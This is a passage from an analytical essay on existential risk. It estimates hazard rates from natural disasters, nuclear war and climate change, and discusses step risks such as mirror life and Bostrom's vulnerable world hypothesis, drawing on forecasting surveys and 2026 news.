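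The frequency of large natural disasters provides another check on the bound, which would be wrong if a disaster that reliably killed everyone happened more often than it allows. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. Flood basalts, huge eruptions of lava that geologists link to several mass extinctions, occur about once every 32 million years. Dangerous supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from certain stellar explosions and collisions) are rarer still. Even by a generous count, there have been only 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years.

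One estimate is that supervolcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years. If each one caused human extinction, the extinction rate would exceed the 1 in 87,000 bound. Evidently they don't all do so, since humanity has survived at least four eruptions at or above the usual size threshold in the past 100,000 years.

### Baum's objections

Seth Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, agrees that natural disasters with no possible survivors are very unlikely to be frequent. He gets a rate of about 1 in 600,000 a year from the same 200,000-year record, using a rule of thumb for failures that have never happened. But he thinks this record is of little relevance to today's natural risks, because people now live so differently.

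The mathematics supports him on this point. When the rate varies, a long record of survival limits only its average. The last 200 years make up 0.1% of the human record, so if the natural hazard had become ten times greater two centuries ago, the average over 200,000 years would have risen by less than 1%. Survival therefore cannot show whether modern life has made people more vulnerable.

Some of this evidence is reassuring. Ord points out that humans spent about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years on one continent, where a single regional disaster might have killed them all. They now live across the world and grow many different crops. Baum worries about new weaknesses, such as long supply chains and dependence on electricity. A disaster that only subsistence farmers could survive would be far more dangerous if none were left.

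Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. The Carrington event, a solar storm in 1859, disrupted telegraphs. Estimates of how often storms that large occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. Early humans would hardly have noticed one, but today it could damage power grids, satellites and pipelines. Some studies estimate that it would cost trillions of dollars and that recovery would take several years. Baum grants that these studies don't suggest civilisation would collapse. He worries more about stronger storms, like those of 660 BCE, 775 and 994, whose effects on modern technology are less well studied.

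He also notes that some natural hazards have a high yearly probability. One estimate gives a 1.6% chance each year of a pandemic that kills at least 0.1% of the world's population. But an existential catastrophe would be far rarer than a pandemic that severe. COVID-19 probably passed that threshold without threatening extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. For a natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing human extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the earlier risk by at least 14 on the loosest bound, or 870 on the tightest. Such an increase is easiest to defend for pandemics. As Baum observes, a disease that killed one isolated band of early humans might have left no trace, while the same disease could now spread by plane. Even so, an increase of several hundred times needs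 a lot of argument.

### Extinction and collapse without recovery

Baum's objection is much stronger when it comes to civilisation. The natural hazard rate has to include permanent collapse as well as extinction, so it has two parts:

h = e + c × u.

Here e is the yearly chance of outright extinction, c is the yearly chance that a natural disaster causes civilisation to collapse without killing everyone, and u is the chance that the survivors never rebuild. The long record of human survival is evidence that e cannot be very high, but it is almost no evidence about c, because for most of that time there was no civilisation to collapse.

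The same method gives much weaker bounds for c. Civilisation in any form is about 10,000 years old, so a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long corresponds to a collapse rate of 1 in 4,300 a year. If only the last two centuries of industrial civilisation are relevant, the rate is 1 in 87 a year, which is too high to be reassuring.

The risk then depends heavily on u. If, for illustration, natural disasters caused a collapse once in 1,000 years and 1% of collapses were permanent, the annual risk of a permanent collapse would be 1 in 100,000, nearly nine times the tightest bound on extinction. If only one collapse in 10,000 were permanent, the risk would be 1 in 10 million a year, which is negligible.

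Baum reports that Bostrom and Ord expect survivors to recover in most cases, and that he and several co-authors reached a less optimistic view in 2019. He describes one way u could be high even if rebuilding is possible. If large solar storms arrive every few centuries, each might bring down an electrical civilisation before people had learned to protect it, so they would keep recovering without getting any further. This is speculative, because no modern global civilisation has ever collapsed, and a rebuilt society's grid operators might learn from the last storm.

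Baum does not estimate c or u, and says his conclusions about the size of the risk are tentative. The natural risk of permanent collapse may still be low, but his argument shows that confidence in a low rate has to come from studying the hazards and the ability of societies to recover from them, rather than from the age of the species.

He also suggests abandoning the distinction between natural and anthropogenic risks. He counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an asteroid exploded in the atmosphere or hit the ground and caused some kind of military reaction. If a government mistook such an event for a nuclear attack, a small asteroid could start a nuclear war. Most of the danger in that case comes from the weapons, so it seems better to count it as an anthropogenic state risk, provided it isn't left out altogether.

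The distinction is still useful for judging evidence and estimating rates, and Ord draws the line where the argument from survival stops working. Baum focuses more on reducing the risks. Many precautions, such as stronger infrastructure and local food production, protect against disasters of either kind, so it makes sense to ignore the distinction when choosing them.

### Asteroids: a rate that people can lower

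The average rate of asteroid impacts has hardly changed over human history, but the risk for the coming century has fallen sharply in a few decades. Astronomers believe they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across and about 95% of the roughly 920 between 1 and 10 kilometres. Ord puts the chance of a 10-kilometre impact in an average century at 1 in 1.5 million. He puts it at about a hundredth of that for the next century, because none of the known large asteroids is on course to hit the Earth.

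The search for smaller asteroids is far less complete. *Newsletter November 2026*, from the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre, lists 42,832 known near-Earth asteroids. Of the known near-Earth objects, 2,195 have some chance of hitting the Earth, though usually a very low one. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Астрономы каталогизировали 40-тысячный околоземный астероид*, a news report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says astronomers have found only about 30% of asteroids between 100 and 300 metres across. Asteroids of this size could devastate a region but are much too small to threaten humanity directly.

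Once astronomers find an asteroid, they also need to know its orbit precisely. In March 2021, radar observations ruled out the remaining possible impacts by Apophis, including one in 2068. They reduced the uncertainty about its position during its 2029 flyby from hundreds of kilometres to a few. Very few instruments can make such observations. The Arecibo telescope, which had observed 802 near-Earth asteroids by radar, closed in 2020, and ESA's NEO Coordination Centre lists the largest antenna at Goldstone in California as under maintenance.

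Comets remain a bigger gap in our knowledge than asteroids. They hit the Earth far less often overall, but Ord says that comets and asteroids around 10 kilometres across are about equally likely to hit. Comets often travel faster and arrive from the outer solar system with little warning. Astronomers know of only 125 near-Earth comets. According to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*, the agency is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look for asteroids and comets in places that are hard to search from the ground, including the direction of the Sun.

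People have also shown that they can move an asteroid. On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre-wide asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. DART weighed about 500 kilograms and was travelling at 6.1 kilometres per second, according to ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026). The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbital period by 33 minutes, much more than scientists had predicted.

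ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in late 2026 to inspect the damage. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes a crater across the full width of one face of Dimorphos, which now tumbles as it orbits, and hundreds of boulders orbiting the two asteroids. Engineers would need to predict such effects before relying on the method in an emergency. Hera is due to move closer in December 2026 and release two small satellites in January 2027, one of which will use radar to look inside an asteroid.

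The push changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, according to Lea (2026), *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system*. If an asteroid were moving in a straight line, that change would put it about 850 kilometres off course after ten years, compared with an Earth radius of about 6,400 kilometres. Orbital motion can multiply the drift a few times, but this kind of deflection still needs many years of warning or a stronger push.

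The collision that changed the speed of Dimorphos would have almost no effect on an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has nearly 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same collision would change its speed by nearly 300,000 times less. Wiblin and colleagues report that none of the deflection methods proposed so far would work on an asteroid of that size. So for the largest asteroids, nearly all the reduction in risk has come from finding them and learning that they will miss Earth.

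Deflection could also create a risk, since the same technology could steer a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. Baum considers this unlikely because anyone who wanted to cause mass destruction would have easier ways to do it.

### Supervolcanoes: a rate that people cannot yet lower

A supervolcanic eruption releases more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock. Ord puts the chance of one in the next hundred years at about 1 in 200, and the chance that one will cause an existential catastrophe in that period at about 1 in 10,000. These estimates imply that about one in 50 such eruptions would cause an existential catastrophe. Both of Ord's numbers are uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite two estimates of the average interval between such eruptions, 17,000 years and 1.1 million years, a difference of a factor of about 65.

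The main danger from a very large volcanic eruption is famine. Sulphur gas rises into the stratosphere and forms droplets that block sunlight, sometimes for years, cooling the surface and shortening the growing season. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, now looks less likely to have nearly wiped out humanity than it once did. In some climate models, it cooled the world by 8 to 17°C, and genetic evidence suggested that the human population fell sharply at about that time. But newer modelling finds cooling of less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

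Toba is therefore decent evidence that humans can survive a supervolcano, but poor evidence that a modern economy could. The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland stopped air travel across northern Europe, even though Toba threw out about 20,000 times as much material. Baum cites research that identifies seven places where even a moderate eruption could cause worldwide disruption, including areas near the shipping lanes of the Strait of Malacca and the chip factories of Taiwan.

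Nobody has ever observed the build-up to a supervolcanic eruption, so there are no known warning signs. If a large amount of magma began to move beneath Yellowstone, Ord says, scientists would not know whether to expect an eruption within a year, in 70 years or never. Trying to prevent an eruption could also make things worse. For example, someone has suggested building a mountain on top of a supervolcano to hold it down, but this might only increase the pressure. Ord doubts that such experiments would be worth it when the risk is already so low. It is safer to prepare to feed people through several years of failed harvests, which would also help after an asteroid impact.

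## Anthropogenic state risks: nuclear weapons and climate change

Governments created the danger from nuclear weapons, but it continues from year to year much as the danger from volcanoes does. The invention of the bomb was a step, but since then a growing number of countries have kept weapons ready to use, and in any year a crisis or a false alarm could lead someone to launch them. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out that the total risk therefore grows as long as the weapons exist, even if the yearly risk stays low.

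### What eighty years of survival can show

The argument from survival gives a useful limit on natural risks because humans have lived with them for at least 200,000 years, but we have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80. A catastrophe rate of 2.3/80, or roughly 1 in 35 a year, would still leave a one-in-ten chance of getting through those 80 years without a catastrophe, so the record rules out only rates higher than almost anyone believes.

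The short record is still weak evidence that the rate is not very high. Suppose someone thinks that the yearly chance of nuclear war has always been either 0.1% or 2%, and gives the two rates even odds. The chance of 80 years without a war is 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%, at the lower rate and 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%, at the higher one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the higher rate after 80 years without a war is

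(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.92) ≈ 0.18.

So the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 18%, or to slightly more than that if one allows for survivorship bias. The probability-weighted average of the two rates falls from 1.05% to about 0.44% a year. Even after this change, someone who started with even odds should take the 2% rate seriously.

The same record provides little evidence for choosing between two low rates. If the annual rate were either 0.1% or 0.01%, the chance of 80 years without a war would be 92% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower. A starting probability of 50% for the higher rate would fall only to 48%. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although the danger was surely much higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in a quiet year.

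### The yearly chance of a nuclear war

Since the record settles so little, researchers usually split the hazard rate into two factors:

h = w × k,

where w is the yearly chance of a nuclear war and k is the chance that such a war is an existential catastrophe. To take round numbers purely for illustration, a 1% chance of war each year and a 0.1% chance that the war is an existential catastrophe give a hazard rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,000 per century.

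Ord reaches almost the same total from different estimates. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end human potential at 2%. His w is therefore about 0.05% a year, a twentieth of the illustrative figure, and his k is twenty times the illustrative one. Two people could agree on the existential risk from nuclear weapons even if one thinks a nuclear war this century is more likely than not and the other thinks it very unlikely.

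One way to estimate w is to list near misses, judge how likely each was to end in war, and add up the results. In one near miss, at about three o'clock one morning in 1979, four American command centres saw what looked like a large missile attack. The raw data from the warning systems showed no missiles. Someone had accidentally fed a realistic simulation of a Soviet attack into the live system.

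A fault tree makes those judgements more explicit. It starts with the outcome, works backwards through the failures that could produce it, and multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all happen together. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false alarm happens once every ten years, that staff fail to catch one in 50 of them before a leader has to decide, and that the leader launches in one in ten of those cases. The rate of accidental war would then be 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.02% a year. If the last two guesses are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result will be wrong by a factor of nine.

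The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had trouble assessing near misses. They had to decide which incidents to count and how dangerous each one was, and some incidents may still be secret. Those who gave more weight to Cold War near misses tended to give higher forecasts. A near miss is ambiguous evidence because it shows both that a warning system failed and that people caught the failure in time.

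The tournament asked 169 people to forecast catastrophes and try to persuade one another. They couldn't agree on a base rate for nuclear war either. Most counted zero past catastrophes, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer people than the tournament's definition required. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two in 77 years. One team reported that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

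*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, in which 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The paper also collects older surveys, including one of 11 nuclear experts in 1997 and one that Senator Richard Lugar carried out in 2005. The table puts these and other forecasts on a common yearly scale.

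| Forecast | Event | Probability | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's survey, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
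| 2022 tournament, nuclear experts | Over 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Over 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| Ord, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war within a century | 5% | 0.05% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differences between the questions. A single bomb in one city would count as a nuclear attack in the first row, but killing a tenth of humanity would take something like a war between great powers. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 forecasting report, gives a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year. The forecasters thought this was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War, and that the most likely route to escalation was an accident or a response to a false alarm.

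Even so, none of these numbers deserves much confidence. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for forecasters' skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. Good forecasters can also disagree enormously about rare events. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

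I think a reasonable estimate for the chance of a large nuclear war is about 0.05% to 1% a year, and the evidence somewhat favours the lower half of that range.

 The lower figures come from forecasters with better records and from questions about larger wars.

### How likely a nuclear war is to be an existential catastrophe

The explosions in a nuclear war could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, but most people live far from any likely target. During the Cold War, many expected radioactive fallout to kill the rest. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that even the arsenals at the height of the Cold War could not have produced enough fallout to threaten extinction.

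The more serious threat is nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. In 2022, Xia and colleagues estimated that over 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues had modelled the fires in 2019 and found that they would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects on the climate.

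This disagreement is mainly about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and nobody can test either directly. Participants in the 2022 tournament questioned whether soot from volcanic eruptions is a good guide to soot from burning cities. Some also noted that many nuclear winter researchers have campaigned for arms control, though one team admitted it was hard to tell whether the alarming models or the campaigning came first.

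Famine on the scale that Xia and colleagues describe would be the worst disaster in history, but billions of people would survive. Carl Sagan thought nuclear winter could cause human extinction. The scientists now working on it don't think it would, which Ord found telling because they might be expected to hold the most extreme views. New Zealand and south-eastern Australia are unlikely targets with mild coastal climates and plenty of fish, and Ord sees no clear reason why industrial society would collapse there.

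His 2% mostly covers risks that nobody has modelled. Scientists did not propose nuclear winter until 38 years after the first nuclear weapons, so there may be other effects they have yet to discover. A future arms race could also produce ten or a hundred times as many weapons, which would make even fallout a threat to human survival again.

The Forecasting Research Institute tournament gives another rough estimate of k. Its superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 0.074%, and its nuclear experts at 0.55%. Dividing these figures by the same groups' forecasts for the death of a tenth of humanity gives about 2% and 7%. Dividing one median by another is crude, and there were only 13 nuclear experts. The two groups differed by a factor of two on the chance of a catastrophe but by a factor of more than seven on the chance of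 extinction, which suggests they disagreed more about the consequences of a war than about whether one would happen.

Those extinction figures leave out the possibility that many people survive but never rebuild civilisation. Ord reports that some people think recovery is 99.9% likely, while others think it is 10% likely. He is more hopeful than the second group because civilisation arose independently more than five times. But Wiblin pointed out to him that the industrial revolution happened only once.

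### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

Both factors can change as governments build weapons, put them on alert or negotiate. According to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), nine countries held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. The total has usually fallen each year since the Cold War because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than countries have deployed new ones. SIPRI expects the trend to reverse soon.

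The number of nuclear warheads available for use has begun to rise. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put it at about 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Russia and the United States own about 83% of these. China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

The size of the arsenals probably matters most for k, because it limits how many cities could burn. The chance of an accidental war depends more on the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that countries keep on high alert, since leaders who believe they are under attack may have only minutes to decide whether to launch them.

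New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side at most 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), its expiry left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although it promised to respect the limits.

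President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the American government wanted any new agreement to include China, and that China refused. In May, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

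In November 2026, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not commit to cutting their arsenals. Reagan and Gorbachev had made the same declaration in 1985, and it helped lead to major treaties in 1987 and 1991.

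The forecasters in the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues would probably have given the declaration alone little weight. The median respondent thought that summits between rival countries made no difference to the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. By contrast, respondents thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and the median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. The experts' median estimate of the chance of such an invasion by 2030 was 25%.

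### Climate change: a hazard that grows

Nuclear danger can rise or fall from one year to the next, but the danger from climate change accumulates because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time. Each year's emissions add to a stock that keeps warming the planet. The concentration of carbon dioxide rose from about 280 parts per million before the industrial revolution to 412 in 2019.

The risk accumulates faster as the stock grows. For example, if the hazard rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to time, so that h = at for some constant a, the accumulated risk after t years is the area under the hazard curve, at²/2. Doubling the time then quadruples the accumulated risk, whereas at a constant hazard rate it would only double it. Dividing a risk estimate for the next hundred years by a hundred therefore overstates the annual hazard now and understates it later in the century.

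Temperatures may jump rather than rise smoothly as carbon dioxide accumulates. Warming could thaw permafrost, releasing methane that would cause more warming. In one 2019 model, low clouds that reflect sunlight break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, adding another 8°C of warming. This result is very uncertain, and the threshold is more than three times the 2019 concentration.

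Thresholds make climate change resemble a step risk in one respect. If there is a dangerous threshold at some unknown greenhouse gas concentration, the chance of crossing it depends mainly on how high the concentration goes. Another decade at a level already reached adds less danger than a decade of further increases, although some effects of past emissions take a long time to appear. Slowing emissions without stopping them might therefore only postpone the crossing, but would give people more time to adapt or find a way to avoid it.

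It is hard to see how warming would kill everyone directly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thinks doubling the carbon dioxide concentration would probably warm the world by 2.5 to 4°C. Burning all the fossil fuels that people could confidently reach might cause 9 to 13°C of warming by 2300, according to leading models that Wiblin and colleagues cite from Ord's book. Even then, many coastal areas would remain habitable.

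Ord had hoped to rule out a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and the Earth becomes like Venus. He found good papers arguing that it could not happen, but he told Fitch that they had not conclusively settled the question. A related "moist greenhouse", with warming of tens of degrees, was also hard to exclude. Very severe warming would be so far outside human experience that he thought nobody could be more than about 99% sure humanity would survive it. He bases this judgement on how far current science can be trusted and offers no specific mechanism for extinction. Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes, so the lack of a known mechanism may partly reflect a lack of study.

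### Direct risks and risk factors

Climate change could also make other catastrophes more likely. Ord calls anything that does this a risk factor. He measures a risk factor by asking how much total existential risk would fall if the factor disappeared and everything else stayed the same.

His main example is war between great powers. He thinks that ruling it out for the next century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. A tenth of his total of one in six is one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. His direct estimate for nuclear war is only 0.1 percentage points, so most of the effect must come through other dangers. Countries that expect to fight each other build more weapons and find it harder to cooperate on new technologies. He pointed out to Fitch that great powers were rivals when the atomic bomb was developed and during the arms race that followed.

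The contributions of different risk factors can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% probability and can happen only if there is both a great-power war and severe climate stress. Removing either one would prevent it, so each contributes the full 2%. For the same reason, a table that already includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI shouldn't have an additional row for great-power war. Much of its contribution is already counted in the other rows.

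Ord guesses that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to existential risk as a risk factor, compared with 0.1 as a direct risk. He thinks it does this mainly by straining governments and international institutions, which leaves them less able to deal with other problems. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge think the danger is much larger, partly because they worry more about the collapse of civilisation.

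Combinations of disasters often add less risk than they seem to. Suppose there is a one-in-20 chance of extreme warming, and that such warming would make an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. If the starting risk from natural pandemics is 1 in 10,000, as Ord estimates, the extra risk is 1/20 × 9/10,000, or less than 1 in 20,000. A risk factor matters much more if it affects one of the larger risks. Raising the combined risk from engineered pandemics and AI by a tenth would add more than a percentage point.

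Risk factors also affect the timing of steps. Great-power rivalry could raise h by making nuclear war more likely each year, and raise r by making governments less careful with a dangerous new technology. The second effect matters only if governments take the step while the rivalry lasts.

### What leaving each state would take

Countries can reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe while nuclear weapons still exist. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that a secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would reduce this risk by 25%, and that reviews of safeguards against accidental use would reduce it by 20%. They expected a package of six policies, including these two, to halve the risk. But they gave each of the two only a 15% chance of adoption within about three years. Even at half the hazard rate, humanity would eventually need to end its exposure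 to this risk.

The most obvious way to end this hazard is to abolish nuclear weapons, with inspections strict enough that no country could hide any. People would still know how to build them, and a country that expected a war might race to rebuild its arsenal before its rivals did. Abolition would therefore lower the hazard a great deal but might not end it. Another way is for countries to stop being enemies. Britain and France, for example, both have nuclear weapons, but neither seriously fears an attack from the other.

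Eliminating the existential risk from nuclear weapons might not require abolishing them. If arsenals became too small to cause a severe nuclear winter, a nuclear war would still be terrible but would be much less likely to destroy humanity's future. Scientists disagree about how much smoke a war would produce, so it is hard to say how small the arsenals would have to be. If Xia and colleagues are right about a war between India and Pakistan, even arsenals far smaller than those of Russia and the United States could starve billions of people.

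To leave the state of risk created by climate change, countries would first have to cut their net emissions to about zero, which would stop the stock of carbon dioxide in the air from growing. Much of that carbon dioxide would stay there for centuries, so the hazard would take time to return to its earlier level. Leaving the state sooner would require removing carbon dioxide on a vast scale. This is far too expensive at present, though a much more capable technology such as superintelligence might change that.

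## Anthropogenic step risks other than AI, and the order in which technologies arrive

Nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions already exist, so the timing question is how soon people can make them safe. Most step risks on McAleese's list come from things that nobody has built yet. The usual examples are engineered pathogens, mirror-image bacteria and self-replicating nanotechnology.

An engineered pathogen is a microbe that someone has made more dangerous by altering it. Natural pathogens need living hosts to spread, which limits how deadly they tend to become, but a person who wanted to cause a catastrophe would not care about that limit. Mirror-image bacteria would be built from reversed versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Nanotechnology here means tiny machines that assemble products molecule by molecule. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the idea famous, along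 with the worry that such machines might copy themselves without limit.

All of these things could multiply. Forty doublings turn one copy into about a trillion, so a single escape might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They are listed as step risks mainly for this reason, since none of them can escape until someone first makes it.

### Mirror life: a step that people might never take

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and most of its important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each molecule.

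In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating such an organism. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), called for a broad discussion of what to do and was published alongside a 299-page technical report on the evidence. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (The Straits Times) explains that immune systems and digestive enzymes recognise molecules largely by their shape and often cannot act on mirror versions. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse) describes the report's worst case, in which mirror organisms spread across the world, fatally infect humans and drive vulnerable species to extinction.

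The warning deserves extra weight because some of the people who gave it had wanted to build mirror organisms. Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards creating mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Several of her co-authors had also regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal, but changed their minds because of their own analysis.

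Even so, nobody has ever observed a mirror bacterium, and some of its expected properties might limit the danger. It would find fewer nutrients it could use. British scientific advisers have noted that its reversed structure might help it evade immune systems but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news.

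Much of this uncertainty is about a fact of nature, as it was with igniting the atmosphere. The first release would largely settle whether a hardy mirror bacterium would thrive in the wild. The comparison is imperfect because the first mirror bacterium released might be feeble, and if it died out, that would be only weak evidence about a hardier strain.

The 2024 group thought that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND, gives a range of ten to thirty years. Scientific and official bodies have already begun discussing the risks. *mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) announced meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. In 2026, the UN Secretary-General's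 scientific advisory board warned that self-replicating mirror cells could have catastrophic effects in some scenarios, according to kz24.news, and specialists met again in Singapore on 28 September. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists now want governments to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily.

RAND also published a strategy in July 2026 to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises why RAND thinks governments would fail if they regulated mirror life as they often regulate other technologies, by watching what it does and correcting their mistakes. There would be few reliable warning signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded. RAND recommends that the United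 States work with China from the start, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was supposed to prevent.

We would lose fairly little by giving up mirror organisms. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make them without creating anything that reproduces. It was harder to separate the useful from the dangerous in nuclear physics in 1940, when governments were at war and feared that their enemies would get the bomb first.

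Nearly all experts agree that creating mirror life is a bad idea, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds that preventing it is harder than one might expect. Someone might reject the scientists' warning, trust their own containment or want a biological weapon. People also have to keep refusing to take the step for as long as they are able to. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody broke a ban, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 63%. A ban therefore turns the decision to take a step into a kind of state risk, with a hazard rate that depends on how well the ban works and how easy the technology has become.

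### How a step creates a lasting state

Inventions that others can copy create a lasting state of risk more directly, as nuclear weapons did. Engineered pathogens would do the same, and the knowledge and equipment to make them would probably reach more people every year.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a general account of how an invention can do this. His thought experiment begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Governments could hardly have eliminated those materials, and eventually people with various motives would have started destroying cities.

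The hypothesis is that the urn of possible inventions contains at least one such black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
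- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities by how the damage comes about. His types fit the distinction between state and step risks quite well, as the right-hand column shows.

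| Type | Bostrom's example | How the damage comes about | State or step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals misuse a weapon that is easy to make | State, once the method spreads |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack first | State, while those reasons last |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people each do a little damage | State, with a growing hazard |
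| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people use something with a hidden danger | Step |

For the first type, a simple formula shows how the hazard rate depends on the spread of a technology. Let N people be able to cause a catastrophe, and let each have a probability q of doing so in a given year. If one success is enough and they act independently, the hazard rate is

h ≈ Nq.

Suppose q is one in a million. With 10,000 capable people, the hazard rate is 1% a year. If cheaper equipment and better instructions raise the number of capable people to a million, the hazard rate rises to 100% a year, and the chance of getting through one year falls to exp(−1), or about 37%.

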